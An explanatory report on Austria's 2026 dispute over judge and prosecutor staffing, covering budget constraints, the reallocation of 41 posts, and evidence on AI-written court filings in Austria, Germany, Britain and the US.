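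### Whether staffing has kept up

According to *trend*, Kanduth told the press conference that the number of judges had grown by 3 percent since 2016, while the number of police officers had risen by 16 percent and the number of lawyers by 17 percent. He said the ministers' political staff had more than doubled, from 163 to 364.

Sporrer's figures bear out both the 3 percent and Zadić's claim of more than 600 new posts. The staff plans for 2020 to 2024 added 645 posts in the justice ministry's area:

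| Group | New posts, 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Judges | 70 |
| Prosecutors | 88 |
| Trainee judges | 40 |
| Other staff | 447 |

Only about one in nine of the new posts was for a judge. Those 70 posts increased the number of judges' posts by 3.5 percent, close to Kanduth's 3 percent. Zadić's figure is correct for the ministry as a whole, but the complaint is about the number of judges. The other new posts may still have reduced judges' workload if some of them went to the court offices.

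If nothing else changed, 88 new posts raised the number of prosecutors by about 18 percent in four years, more than the increase Kanduth gives for the police since 2016. The associations' complaint about neglect therefore fits judges much better than prosecutors, at least for that period.

CEPEJ's data confirm the figure for lawyers, whose number rose by about 16 percent between 2016 and 2024. They also show 11 percent more judges, but this count includes the administrative courts and jumped by 290 from 2021 to 2022, probably because the method changed. Growth rates are a poor measure of need. More police officers may lead to more criminal cases, but civil lawsuits became rarer even as the number of lawyers rose. The argument about political staff concerns fairness in saving money and has no bearing on how many judges the country needs. The ministry's workload figures are much better evidence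 of need.

### How Austria compares with other EU countries

The European Commission's report is not independent evidence for the figure of about 250 additional posts, which Kanduth's association supplied and the report attributes to it. The association announced in July that the report confirmed a considerable need for staff, but the Commission itself found that resources are stable and that the courts still work efficiently. It did not recommend that Austria appoint more judges.

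CEPEJ's figures for 2024 give a mixed picture:

| | Austria | EU median |
|---|---|---|
| Judges per 100,000 inhabitants | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Other court staff per 100,000 inhabitants | 60.7 | 59.4 |
| Other court staff per judge | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Civil and commercial cases, first instance | 132 days | 248 days |
| Criminal cases, first instance | 108 days | 128 days |
| Administrative cases, first instance | 327 days | 327 days |

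Austria has about a quarter more judges per inhabitant than the median EU country. This is the best argument against the associations' case, especially since Austria also has almost 700 Rechtspfleger, who decide matters that judges handle in some other countries. But 1,018 of the 2,670 judges counted work on administrative cases, many of them at provincial courts outside the justice ministry's responsibility. The district courts could therefore be short of judges despite the high national average.

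The low number of staff per judge supports Fischer's proposal. Austria has about as many court employees per inhabitant as the median country, but they support more judges. Moving posts from support staff to judges, as Sporrer now plans, would further reduce the number of staff per judge.

CEPEJ calculates the durations in the table by dividing the number of open cases by the number completed in a year and multiplying by 365. It does not follow individual cases, and some people wait much longer than the average. Fischer told Weichhart that after a four-hour hearing without a judgment, the next date may be at least six months away.

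Civil cases are nevertheless much faster than in most of the EU, and they became faster as the load rose. Their calculated duration fell from 142 days in 2022 to 132 in 2024, and the courts completed about as many cases as they received. This is hard to reconcile with a shortage of more than a tenth of the judges they need.

The associations say courts are fast despite a high calculated workload because judges make up for the staff shortage with unpaid overtime. If judges did all the work that the calculation showed for 2025, their unpaid share would have been equivalent to about 225 posts, worth roughly €31 million a year. The other possible explanation is that cases take less time than in 2009, which would make the true workload lower than calculated. A new time survey could distinguish between these explanations, but the ministry has postponed it.

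Audit findings are of little help here because the Rechnungshof's *Steuerung Qualitätssicherung gerichtlicher Strafverfahren* (2015), an audit of how courts manage criminal proceedings, appeared years before the workload began to rise.

Sporrer's figures show resignations falling, although Kanduth says that more and more colleagues are leaving. Across all judges and prosecutors, 14 resigned in 2022, 10 in 2023, 9 in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 1 in the first three months of 2026. If the overtime were driving people out, the number should be rising. However, these numbers are tiny for a workforce of more than 2,600, and they do not cover sick leave, early retirement or a switch to part-time work, where exhaustion might show first. Wukovits and Fischer both report more illness among their colleagues but give no figures.

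Delays are easier to find at the administrative courts. Their cases took 327 days in 2024, up from 313 the year before, and they completed 96 cases for every 100 they received. Heute's *Justiz schlägt Alarm* (2026) reported 22,660 open cases at the Federal Administrative Court in October 2026, about 100 per judge's post. The staffing calculation that Sporrer describes covers only district courts, regional courts and prosecutors' offices, so the load figures at the centre of the dispute exclude the court with the most visible backlog.

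## The government's case: repair the budget, cut tasks and move posts

Justice minister Sporrer agrees that judges and prosecutors have too much work. In parliament's debate on the justice budget on 8 July 2026, she said there were too few posts and that courts and prosecutors were working at their limit. She also pointed out that Austria ranks among the best in the EU's comparison of justice systems for length of proceedings and public trust. When the protest began in October, she credited the staff with keeping the courts fast despite scarce resources, according to trend.

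She disagrees with the associations about when help can come and who should pay for it. She argued in October that the government first had to put the state's finances in order, and that geopolitical events were putting extra strain on the budget. She promised relief in the meantime from within the justice system, through fewer tasks, digitalisation and the ministry's own AI tools. The ministry has held this position since at least June 2025. According to parliament's published record, the ministry's representative in a budget debate that month regretted the lack of posts and promised to direct existing money to where it was most needed.

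### A budget without new posts

Austria's budget deficit reached 4.7 percent of economic output in 2024, above the EU limit of 3 percent. In July 2025 the EU opened an excessive deficit procedure, which requires Austria to correct the deficit by 2028. The budget for 2027 and 2028 covers the last two years before that deadline, and the EU's fiscal rules shape the planning, according to the guide by parliament's Budgetdienst.

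In June 2026 the government announced that it would cut 2,000 posts in the public service, with justice, security and education exempt. Lindorfer (2026) reported in the Kurier article *Doppelbudget* that Sporrer had argued behind the scenes for additional posts. Her coalition partners reminded her that they had all agreed at the start of the negotiations that the number of posts could not rise anywhere. The finance ministry (BMF) lists 12,516 posts in the justice ministry's area for both 2026 and 2027.

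Lindorfer also quotes an unnamed source, who explained the rule by saying that the state should not add staff to an inefficient system and that the previous government had "thrown money" at its problems. The charge of inefficiency is hard to reconcile with the results Sporrer praised in parliament, since Austria's civil courts take about half as long as the EU median.

Filling 320 posts would cost about €45 million a year, too little to make a visible difference to the deficit, so cost alone doesn't explain the refusal. The coalition probably worries more about precedent, because ministries that are losing posts would ask for exceptions too. Judges also compete with other parts of the justice system. In the July debate, a coalition member said that prison staff were under massive pressure because of overcrowding, according to Parlament. Another speaker wanted to merge district courts and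 spend the savings on prisons.

Kanduth pointed Lindorfer to Germany, where the federal government is giving the states €500 million for court staff and digitalisation, with around 2,000 new posts planned. Germany has about nine times Austria's population, so a proportionate programme in Austria would create about 220 posts, close to the number of judges missing at the district and regional courts.

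Some members of the coalition see parliament as part of the problem. Klaus Fürlinger of the ÖVP said in July that lawmakers too often pass something just because an occasion arises, and that they think too little about the consequences for the courts. He called the rules on seizing mobile phones a "bureaucratic monster". Passing fewer such laws would cost the state nothing, but it would only slow the growth of the courts' workload.

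### What the task review can save

In the Kurier leading article *Stillstand in der Justiz*, Gebhart (2026) complained that the struggle was more about posts than about reforms. The government's main reform is the task review, which the judges' and prosecutors' associations supported from the beginning. They also helped to work out its roughly 210 proposals. Ulrich argued in a 2025 editorial in the Österreichische Richterzeitung that even a serious review would not solve all staffing problems, but that there was no alternative to it.

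According to Sporrer, the first measures were part of the act accompanying the budget. The June draft of that act contained two examples that show how such savings work:

- It raised the threshold above which certain cases go to a court with lay judges from €50,000 to €100,000.
- It dropped the second professional judge in some trials.

A second judge has to sit through the whole trial, so hearing a 20-hour trial with one judge instead of two saves at least 20 hours of judicial time. It also means one fewer person checks the evidence and the reasoning. In its opinion on the draft, the GÖD-Bundesvertretung Richterinnen und Richter, Staatsanwältinnen und Staatsanwälte called the relief "a drop on a hot stone", the German equivalent of a drop in the ocean.

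Another 17 measures are due to take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Summer, the ministry had still not said in early November what they were. Some may be part of the changes Sporrer announced in October. She wants parties in civil cases to present their arguments and evidence earlier, and she promised more efficient criminal proceedings without giving details.

Summer cites an internal estimate that the 210 proposals together would free only 10 to 15 posts. That is 3 to 5 percent of the shortage the associations claimed in October. If the courts' workload kept growing as it did between 2024 and 2025, the whole task review would offset about three months of growth.

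Summer does not explain how the association arrived at its estimate. As a party to the dispute, the association has an interest in a low number, but it also knows the proposals well because it helped write them. Fifteen posts are about 0.7 percent of all judges' posts at the district and regional courts and all prosecutors' posts combined, equivalent to saving about 17 minutes in a 40-hour week. The 210 proposals could plausibly save more if they included a few large ones, such as removing a whole type of case from the courts.

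The ministry does not seem to have published its own estimate, which could settle the matter. In her June answer to parliament, *Auslastung der Gerichte und Staatsanwaltschaften österreichweit*, Sporrer (2026) gives no number of posts or hours. She writes that the task review helps to cushion bottlenecks "in individual areas", but her tables in the same document show loads above 100 percent in every region, at both district and regional courts. The ministry was more candid in July, when it told Kurier that simpler procedures and digitalisation would not fully replace the missing staff.

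A successful task review might not show up in the official figures, because the workload is calculated from average case times from 2009. If a reform makes each case shorter, the calculated workload stays the same until the ministry replaces those averages. The associations could then keep reporting the same shortage after their members' work had become somewhat lighter, and the government would have no data to prove them wrong.

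### Where the 41 posts come from

The coalition's rule left Sporrer only the option of moving posts. According to Lindorfer, if the justice ministry saved posts in administration through digitalisation or AI, it could use them elsewhere in its staff plan. In a television interview on 11 November, Sporrer said that the budget did not provide for more staff, but that she would be able to provide "very clear" additional resources by converting posts (News.at, *Sporrer verspricht mehr Personal für Staatsanwälte*, 2026).

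In early December she announced 41 posts, and the Richtervereinigung published how they would be distributed. The table compares the posts with the shortages the associations have claimed for each group.

| Where the posts go | New posts | Claimed shortage | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and criminal courts | 25 | more than 250 | about 10% |
| Federal Administrative Court | 6 | at least 40 | about 15% |
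| Prosecutors' offices | 10 | about 70 | about 14% |

If all 25 posts at the civil and criminal courts go to the district and regional courts, their average load will fall from about 115 to about 113 percent. If caseloads grew as fast as in 2025, they would cancel out that improvement in about half a year.

Heute's *41 neue Justiz-Posten* (2026) describes the plan as an internal reallocation, so the total of 12,516 posts can stay the same. The posts come from support staff. According to the court staff union, the ministry intends to turn posts in the court offices into judges' posts. They could hardly come from other judges, because in November Summer had already ruled out moving posts between the criminal, civil and administrative courts on the grounds that all three are overloaded.

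Converting clerks' posts into judges' posts costs less than creating new ones, but it still raises the wage bill because a judge costs more than a clerk. Kanduth puts the cost of a judge at €140,000 a year. If a clerk costs half as much, an assumption made only for this calculation, converting 41 posts would add about €2.9 million a year, compared with about €5.7 million for creating 41 new ones.

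The judges' association and the union section for judges and prosecutors took the announcement as a sign that the government had heard them, but objected that moving posts away from support staff does not solve the staffing problem. Critics quoted by Heute spoke of "shifting gaps" and warned of longer proceedings.

The court staff union, GÖD-Justizgewerkschaft, rejected the plan outright in *Verschiedene Gruppen von Bediensteten dürfen nicht gegeneinander ausgespielt werden!* (2026), whose title means "Different groups of employees must not be played off against each other!" Its chairman, Werner Gschwandtner, said that the state should not take urgently needed workers out of the court offices to fill gaps elsewhere. The union demanded that the state create judges' posts only with additional resources. It also complained that the plan was apparently being discussed before anyone consulted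 the staff representatives.

In September the court staff union had announced that it would join the October protest. The reallocation now gives judges and court staff opposing interests, since every judge's post it creates takes one from the court offices. The judges' association may have criticised the plan, which benefits its own members, partly to preserve this alliance.

The government can point out that the staff plans for 2020 to 2024 added 447 posts for employees other than judges, prosecutors and trainee judges, so converting 41 posts would reverse less than a tenth of that increase. But the 447 posts cover the ministry's whole area, and Lindorfer reports that some of the additional staff were media and IT experts, so the court offices may have received only a small share of the new posts.

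### What judges do when support staff are missing

Most court office work has to be done whether or not a clerk is available. A hearing cannot take place if no one sends the summons, and a case stalls if no one notices that a deadline has passed.

GÖD (2024) reported that judges at the Federal Finance Court carry out many administrative tasks themselves, such as writing summonses and preparing their decisions for publication in legal databases. Neither task requires a judge's training.

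Sporrer made a similar argument for support staff in her answer to parliament, six months before she announced the reallocation. She praised the procedural managers as effective support for judges. Besides organising hearings, they draft decisions on costs and fees and administer legal aid, two of the tasks that Fischer, the judge from St. Pölten, wanted to give to cheaper staff.

The effect of converting a clerk's post into a judge's post depends on how much of the clerk's work ends up with judges. Suppose a court gives up one clerk and gains one judge, and both work 1,650 hours a year. If judges have to take over 400 hours of the clerk's work, the court still gains 1,250 hours for deciding cases. If they have to take over all of it, the court gains no time for deciding cases and pays a judge's salary for office work. In practice, the remaining clerks would probably take on some of the work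 and other tasks would be done later, so judges should still gain time overall, but the parties might wait longer for a summons or a copy of the judgment.

The plan therefore makes most sense where digital files have already made office work redundant, because the ministry would then be moving posts that the court offices no longer need. The court staff union denies that such posts exist and says the offices already work under difficult conditions. Austria's low number of court employees per judge supports the union. A workload figure for the court offices, like the one for judges, would be better evidence, but neither the union nor Sporrer's answer provides one.

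### Court fees and ministers' staff

Kanduth has proposed paying for 70 posts out of higher court fees to get around the shortage of money. The posts would cost €9.8 million a year, slightly less than the €10 million to €11 million in extra revenue he expects. The six percent increase probably applied only to fixed fees, since court fees brought in over €1 billion in 2025 and six percent of that would be more than €60 million. Other fees, such as the charge for entering a property purchase in the land register, are a percentage of the value and rise with prices anyway.

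Kanduth's proposal has two weaknesses. Fee revenue normally goes into the general federal budget, and the finance minister has presumably already counted on it, so he would have to replace any money he gave to the courts. The money would also not create any posts by itself. Parliament would have to raise the number of posts in the staff plan, and the coalition agreed not to do that for anyone.

Raising fees again to pay for more judges would meet resistance. In the July debate, a coalition member opposed making proceedings more expensive across the board, because this would restrict people's access to the law and contradict the government's programme. According to Parlament (2025), a critic of the government had complained a year earlier that court and other fees were rising by up to 50 percent. The critic cited the fee for the record of a company's shareholder meeting, which went from €140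 to €210 although, in the critic's view, the state does nothing in return. Spending the extra revenue on judges would answer part of this complaint, because the people who pay the fees would get faster courts in return.

Kanduth also attacked the government's own spending, citing the growth in ministers' political staff. He said their number in the justice ministry had risen from 9 to 16, and concluded that not everyone was contributing equally to repairing the budget. Going back to nine would pay for seven judges at most. Across the whole government, the increase is 201 people. If each cost as much as a judge, which is probably too high an estimate, they would cost about €28 million a year, more than half the cost of full staffing. Part of the growth may come from having three parties in government, each of which needs staff to negotiate with the other two.

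A planned federal prosecutor's office (Bundesstaatsanwaltschaft) would also compete for funds. Heute's *Rot-pinkes Prestigeprojekt kostet jährlich 9 Millionen* (2026) puts its cost at €9 million a year. By Kanduth's figure, that would pay for 64 prosecutors, almost as many as the associations say are missing. The government wants the new office in order to make prosecutions more independent, which hiring more prosecutors under the present system would not achieve.

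## What is known about AI-written filings in Austria

The leaders of the judges' and prosecutors' associations both say that AI-written filings take up their members' time. Neither has published figures on the number of such filings, their average length or the hours they take. The available evidence, which consists of remarks made during the protest, accounts by two judges in Salzburg and a few court decisions, shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

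### Where the figure of 400 pages comes from

The figure comes from one remark by Kanduth in the APA interview that News.at published on 26 September. He attributed such filings to lawyers and, above all, to parties without a lawyer.

Kanduth used the plural, so he apparently meant more than one such filing, but he did not say how many there were, which courts received them or how long they were on average, and he named no case. The 400 pages may also include attachments such as contracts and printed chat messages, which can be long without AI. He estimated how many posts recent laws required but gave no such estimate for AI.

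The public broadcaster ORF then carried the remark, Colliander quoted ORF's version in Sweden on 12 October, and a blogger in Salzburg repeated it a day later. None of them added a case or a count, so they all rest on a single statement by Kanduth, who leads a campaign for more posts. He is in a good position to know what judges complain about, but he may have picked the most striking examples.

Other judges have been less specific. Summer wrote in November that AI-generated filings were already an additional burden, and she distinguished them from the staff shortage, which she said had lasted for years. Weichhart's July article, based on an interview with Fischer, lists the tasks that take up most of judges' time and does not mention AI. This suggests that some overworked judges put other complaints ahead of AI, though a short newspaper piece is weak evidence.

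### The flood of criminal complaints

Prosecutors also speak of a "flood of complaints" (Anzeigenflut). In its report of the press conference on 12 October, trend puts Wukovits's remark about this flood next to her remark about submissions written with AI, which suggests that AI is causing it. But by submissions she may have meant the motions and letters that prosecutors receive about pending cases, not new complaints. She did not say how many complaints arrive, how fast the number is growing or what share of them AI has written.

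The claim is plausible, because a chatbot can turn a quarrel between neighbours into a list of offences with section numbers, and the prosecutor has to check each offence.

Wukovits reported 40 to 60 open investigations for each prosecutor in Vienna, but that figure does not measure this work because it leaves out complaints that never lead to an investigation. The number of complaints received each year and the number that prosecutors drop without investigating would be more useful. Neither Wukovits nor Sporrer gave these figures in their statements on the protest.

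The ministry should have something close to the first, because it uses the number of new cases to estimate how many prosecutors it needs, so the prosecutors' claim would be easier to test than Kanduth's. If chatbots have led to many more complaints, the number of new cases should have risen noticeably since 2023, provided the ministry also counts complaints that lead nowhere. A rise would not prove that AI caused it, since more police officers and new criminal offences also bring in more cases.

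### Cases from Salzburg and the Federal Administrative Court

Two Salzburg judges, Sofia Wörgetter and Claudia Klampfer, gave more concrete examples to the newspaper Salzburger Nachrichten. *KI-Klage in Salzburg* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by someone who works with generative AI every day, summarises their examples, so the details are second-hand.

Wörgetter described a man who sued at the labour and social court with a claim written largely by a chatbot. He demanded a large sum, and filing the claim cost him several thousand euros in court fees, which the chatbot had not warned him about. Labour claims are free of court fees only up to €2,500. Above that, the fee rises with the sum in dispute, and the claimant owes it on filing, whatever the outcome. Januschewsky suspects that the high sum came from the model, because a large demand makes a claim look strong. The man may have chosen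 it himself.

In this case, relying on AI harmed the user. The account does not indicate that the claim was long or took the court much time. The case shows that people in Austria sue with a chatbot's help in a field of law where they need no lawyer, but it is not evidence of extra work for judges. An example that Januschewsky takes from the Salzburg Chamber of Labour also shows harm to the user but is not evidence of extra work for judges. A hotel employee had AI write her resignation without notice, which cost her €4,000.

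Klampfer's examples, which concern the judges' workload, were claims of 200 pages that would fit on five to ten and a statement on documents (Urkundenerklärung) of 7,000 pages. In such a statement, a party comments on the documents in the case, for example on whether they are genuine. This normally takes a few lines per document, so the 7,000 pages may consist largely of copies. At two minutes a page, a judge would need 233 hours to read them all, almost six working weeks, though nobody reads such a long filing that way. Januschewsky presents both examples as products of AI but does not explain how Klampfer knew that AI had written them.

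The Federal Administrative Court (BVwG) decided the best-documented case on 1 September 2026. According to the court's *Bundesverwaltungsgericht verhängt erstmals Strafe wegen KI-Eingaben*, a person challenging a decision of the data protection authority submitted twelve statements in less than four months, totalling several hundred pages with attachments. The court concluded that language models had produced all twelve. The statements kept repeating the points of the original challenge without adding new facts or evidence, and the court fined the sender €200.

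This resembles what Kanduth described, although the pages were spread over twelve filings and he did not refer to the case. Twelve short filings can also be more work than one long one, because the court office has to register each one and the judge has to check whether each contains anything new.

### Why reading takes longer than writing

Before language models, anyone who wanted to send a court 400 pages had to write them, paste them together from other texts or pay someone to do it. That effort kept most filings short. A language model removes it for the author, but the court still has to read the filing. Januschewsky says that writing now costs almost nothing, while checking costs the state as much as before.

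Language models often repeat a point in different words, and a reader can't tell that a passage is repetition without reading it. If a tenant's claim mentions on page 130 that the landlord already knew about the mould in March, that sentence may decide the case.

The judge also has to check the sources. In October 2025 the Supreme Court dealt with an appeal by a man whom a Graz court had convicted of drug trafficking. vienna.at's *"Apparently Without Professional Supervision" Lawyer Files Nullity Complaint with AI* reports that his lawyer had filed it. The Oberster Gerichtshof's *14 Os 95/25i* (2025) states that most of the Supreme Court rulings cited in one part of the appeal did not exist, or at least not on the topic given. The court attributed this part to AI whose output nobody with legal training had checked, and it refused to discuss the arguments.

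The refusal takes up one paragraph, but the five judges first had to find out that the citations were false. They also looked up a passage in the case file that was supposed to contain evidence about the defendant's medication and found none. Another argument relied on the trial testimony of a witness who had never testified at the trial. The court did not attribute these last two errors to AI, so the lawyer may have made them without it.

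An invented ruling is fairly easy to expose, because a search for its reference number finds nothing. Checking whether a filing misrepresents a real ruling takes longer, because the judge has to read the ruling. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors lists a second Austrian Supreme Court case, from November 2025, in which a lawyer had cited one invented ruling and misrepresented four real ones. Wörgetter described a more extreme case in which it emerged at the hearing that none of the supreme court rulings the claimant cited existed.

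The opponent's lawyer cannot skip pages either, even if 190 of them are superfluous, because a civil court may treat any fact the opponent does not dispute as admitted. The reply becomes longer, and the judge has to read that too. The losing party normally pays the winner's legal costs, which should discourage people from filing more than they need. But the bill comes only at the end of the case, and someone without money may never pay it.

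AI can also make a court's work easier. A person who would once have sent in 30 confused handwritten pages may now send six orderly ones. Judges have little reason to complain about such filings or even notice them, so their accounts are probably too negative.

### How many long filings it would take

As a rough illustration of the scale, reading about 125 filings of 400 pages each would fill one judge's working year. This again assumes a reading speed of two minutes a page, and a working year of 1,680 hours (42 weeks of 40 hours).

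The courts would have to receive about 31,500 filings of 400 pages a year to occupy the 250 judges the associations said in October were missing. Each of the 1,478 judges at the district and regional courts would get 21 a year, or one every two and a half weeks. The total would be more than one filing for every three of the roughly 84,000 contested civil and commercial cases that reached the courts in 2024. If 400-page filings were that common, the associations would surely have presented more evidence of them than one remark in an interview.

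Longer filings could not explain the figure of 250 posts, because the staffing calculation behind it does not take their length into account. Kanduth told APA that judges had felt an "enormous additional burden" for six to seven years, which places its start in about 2019 or 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI could have contributed to the shortage later by encouraging people to bring more cases, but nobody has shown that it did.

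Small additions to ordinary filings could take up more time than the extreme cases. The table uses the same assumptions as before and a figure of 84,000 civil cases.

| Extra reading in one year | Hours | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 filings of 400 pages | 1,333 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 filings of 400 pages | 13,333 | 8 |
| 10 extra pages in every civil case | 28,000 | 17 |
| 30 extra pages in every civil case | 84,000 | 50 |
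| 31,500 filings of 400 pages | 420,000 | 250 |

Ten extra pages in every case would take as much time as 2,100 filings of 400 pages, but no newspaper would report on them. A lawyer can easily add these pages by asking a model for further arguments and leaving in the weak ones, because they do the client no harm. Roloff (2026), in *100 Jahre Arbeitsgerichtsgesetz*, writes that AI-written filings make individual cases at German labour courts bulkier. A Munich lawyer quoted in the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports hundreds of pages even in simple civil cases.

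The results depend heavily on reading speed. A judge who skims repetitive text at 30 seconds a page needs a quarter of the hours in the table. A page full of doubtful citations can take much longer than two minutes.

### Why it is hard to tell whether AI wrote a filing

Judges usually infer AI use from the text of a filing. The Oberster Gerichtshof (Supreme Court) wrote that AI had "apparently" produced part of the appeal in the drug case, and it pointed to the false citations. Charlotin lists the use of AI in the second Supreme Court case as "implied". The BVwG was more certain, but it also inferred this from the filings, which the sender had not labelled as AI-written.

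This method finds careless users. If a lawyer checks every citation and deletes the repetition, nobody will notice that a model wrote the draft. The method can also raise false suspicions, because people sent courts rambling filings long before language models existed, and lawyers have long reused text from earlier cases. A judge who has recently seen several AI-written filings may wrongly assume that the next long-winded one is also AI-written. Detection software also misses some AI-written text and flags some text written by people.

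Many filings are also only partly written by AI. A claimant may write down the facts, let a chatbot add the legal arguments and then rewrite half of them. It is not obvious when such a text counts as AI-written, and two judges could classify it differently.

According to Charlotin, the use of AI in filings is necessarily much wider than the database of decisions about invented citations shows. A case enters the database only after a court has noticed invented content and mentioned it in a decision. Lawyers filed the appeals in both of the Supreme Court cases described here. This is consistent with Kanduth's view that the long filings come mainly from people without lawyers, because appeals to the Supreme Court generally require a lawyer.

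### What the courts would have to record

The courts could measure much of the burden without knowing who wrote each filing. They now handle most new cases digitally, so their computer system could count the pages of every filing and, separately, its attachments. The ministry could then compare filings from 2021, before ChatGPT, with those from 2026 for each type of case, at least at courts that already used digital files in 2021.

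The comparison should also separate parties with and without a lawyer. If filings by self-represented parties suddenly became much longer after 2022, this would support Kanduth's account. A steady increase that began years earlier would suggest other causes, such as the growing number of chat messages that people submit as evidence.

Page counts do not show how long judges spend reading, so some judges would also have to record their time, as they did for the staffing calculation in 2009. A few hundred cases might be enough if the judges noted the minutes they spent reading each filing, the minutes they spent checking its citations, and the number of false citations.

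By the time the ministry held its postponed survey, judges would be using new AI tools to read longer filings, so the results could not show separately how much time the filings add and how much the tools save. A small survey before the tools are introduced would avoid this problem.

A question on JustizOnline when people submit a filing could help show how often they use AI. Some would deny using it for fear of annoying the judge, so the answers would give only a minimum. Prosecutors' offices would need to record the number and length of complaints, how many they drop without an investigation and how much time they spend on those.

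## What courts in other countries report about AI-written filings

Without page counts from Austrian courts, reports from abroad are the best way to test whether the judges' complaint is plausible. German and British judges describe much the same problem, though mostly without figures. The best figures come from three studies that compared US federal lawsuits filed before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. All three found a steep rise in lawsuits by people without a lawyer, and two also found a growing amount of text that looked AI-written, but none counted pages.

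### What German judges and lawyers say

Sven Rebehn, federal director of the German judges' federation (Deutscher Richterbund), warned in November 2026 that the courts could hardly keep up with a new wave of AI-generated claims. He was also calling for AI tools for the courts, according to Express' *„Die Ungeduld wächst“* (2026). Later that month Christian Löffler, who chairs the judges' association in the state of Saxony-Anhalt and also wanted AI for judges, told the Mitteldeutsche Zeitung that AI-written filings of hundreds of pages must not paralyse the courts. Mittelstand Cafe's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's press release, adds that more and more people there use AI to challenge official decisions without a lawyer.

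Holger Weimann, the Munich lawyer who reported hundreds of pages in simple civil cases, said in September that AI-written filings were overrunning the courts. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, a group of lawyers in the CSU, Bavaria's governing conservative party, demanded protection against abusive filings. Lawyers would not gain judges' posts, but they lose business when people turn to chatbots. Lausitzer Rundschau's *Justiz in Brandenburg* reports 800 pages of AI material in its headline, twice as many as in Kanduth's example. Both examples show how long a filing can get, but not how long filings usually are.

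Other warnings come from courts where people often appear without a lawyer. *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026) reports that Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, said AI had caused a massive rise in urgent proceedings and could block the justice system. Social courts decide disputes over pensions, health insurance and welfare benefits. They have to deal with urgent applications first, so everyone else waits longer.

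The social law section of another judges' group, Neue Richter*innenvereinigung (2026), wrote in June that AI-generated submissions are only partly relevant to the case and sometimes wrong or invented. German courts, like Austrian ones, still have to examine them carefully.

The same group made a similar complaint about family courts in September. According to *Den Rechtsstaat nicht nur KI-fähig, sondern auch KI-fest machen!* (Reeßing, 2026), the group wanted courts to be able to charge some fees in advance and also targeted applications that merely repeat earlier ones. The Austrian Federal Administrative Court imposed its €200 fine for much the same behaviour.

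Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Klagen vor Arbeitsgerichten* reports that German labour courts are receiving more and more claims and that cases are taking longer. The newspaper warns that AI leads some claimants into unexpected costs, as happened to the man in Salzburg who owed several thousand euros in court fees. The news agency dpa's *Antragsflut* says that cases are piling up at courts, public authorities and arbitration bodies "probably also" because consumers use AI.

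These accounts come from several German states and different kinds of courts, so Austrian judges probably did not invent the problem for their campaign. But Rebehn, Löffler and the CSU lawyers all made their remarks while demanding something from politicians. None of the accounts includes the number of AI-written filings or their average length.

### Employment tribunals in Britain and Ireland

British employment tribunals, which hear disputes between employees and employers, publish case numbers, but these do not show how many claims AI wrote. Claimants pay no fee and need no lawyer, and a chatbot can do much of the remaining work of making a claim.

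New claims rose by 39 percent in a year, as Scottish Legal News reports in *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The backlog of individual claims grew by 55 percent to 64,000 in the year to March 2026 and reached 70,000 by the end of June. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports that the tribunals received 28 percent more individual claims between April and June than a year before but completed 6 percent fewer. Part of the backlog's growth therefore comes from the tribunals completing fewer claims.

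British employment judges told the press that AI was making submissions more numerous and more complex. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* (2026) also reports that they struggle with the length of AI-generated submissions. But according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), the judges describe the evidence for AI's contribution as anecdotal, so headlines that blame AI for the increase overstate the judges' view.

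Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reports that one in three British employers with a growing number of disputes considers AI-written complaints a significant cause. The figure excludes employers that saw no increase in disputes.

The tribunals have also had trouble with urgent applications. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the tribunals issued guidance stressing how rarely they grant interim relief, an order that protects a dismissed employee until the hearing. This resembles Fuchsloch's complaint. A chatbot can suggest an urgent application that a layperson would never have thought of, and even a short one disrupts a judge's day. Page counts would not measure this extra work.

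*AI tools make it 'quicker and easier' to submit worker grievance claims* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports an employment law expert's view that chatbots could be contributing to the rise in complaints to Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, the state body that handles employment disputes. This is also an opinion, but it concerns employment law, as do the British reports and many of the German ones.

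### Lawsuits without a lawyer in US federal courts

The US federal courts publish data on every civil case, including whether each side has a lawyer, so researchers can follow the number of self-represented parties over many years. Anyone may sue there without a lawyer for a flat fee of $405.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed about 4.5 million cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked only at plaintiffs. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compared different groups of plaintiffs. The table excludes lawsuits by prisoners. US fiscal years end on 30 September.

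| Study | Cases covered | Share without a lawyer before ChatGPT | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | All districts, from fiscal year 2005 | about 11% | 16.8% in 2025 |
| Cohen-Sasson | 2.8 million cases, fiscal years 2008 to 2025 | 11.3% | 16.9% on average, 22.3% in the last quarter |
| Zhang and colleagues | 89 of 94 districts, from fiscal year 2005 | 10.7% | 16.8% in 2025 |

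All three studies use the same court records, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It does show that the result does not depend on one team's choices.

Almost all of the increase comes from plaintiffs. According to Shah and Levy, cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 19,705 per year before 2023 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. This fits the AI explanation well, because a chatbot can encourage people to sue but has little influence on who gets sued.

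The increase is also largest in cases where the plaintiff has to write a long account of what happened. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 26 to 38 percent in civil rights cases, but by only half a percentage point in intellectual property cases. In California's small claims courts, where plaintiffs fill in a one-page form and lawyers cannot appear, the number of cases did not rise.

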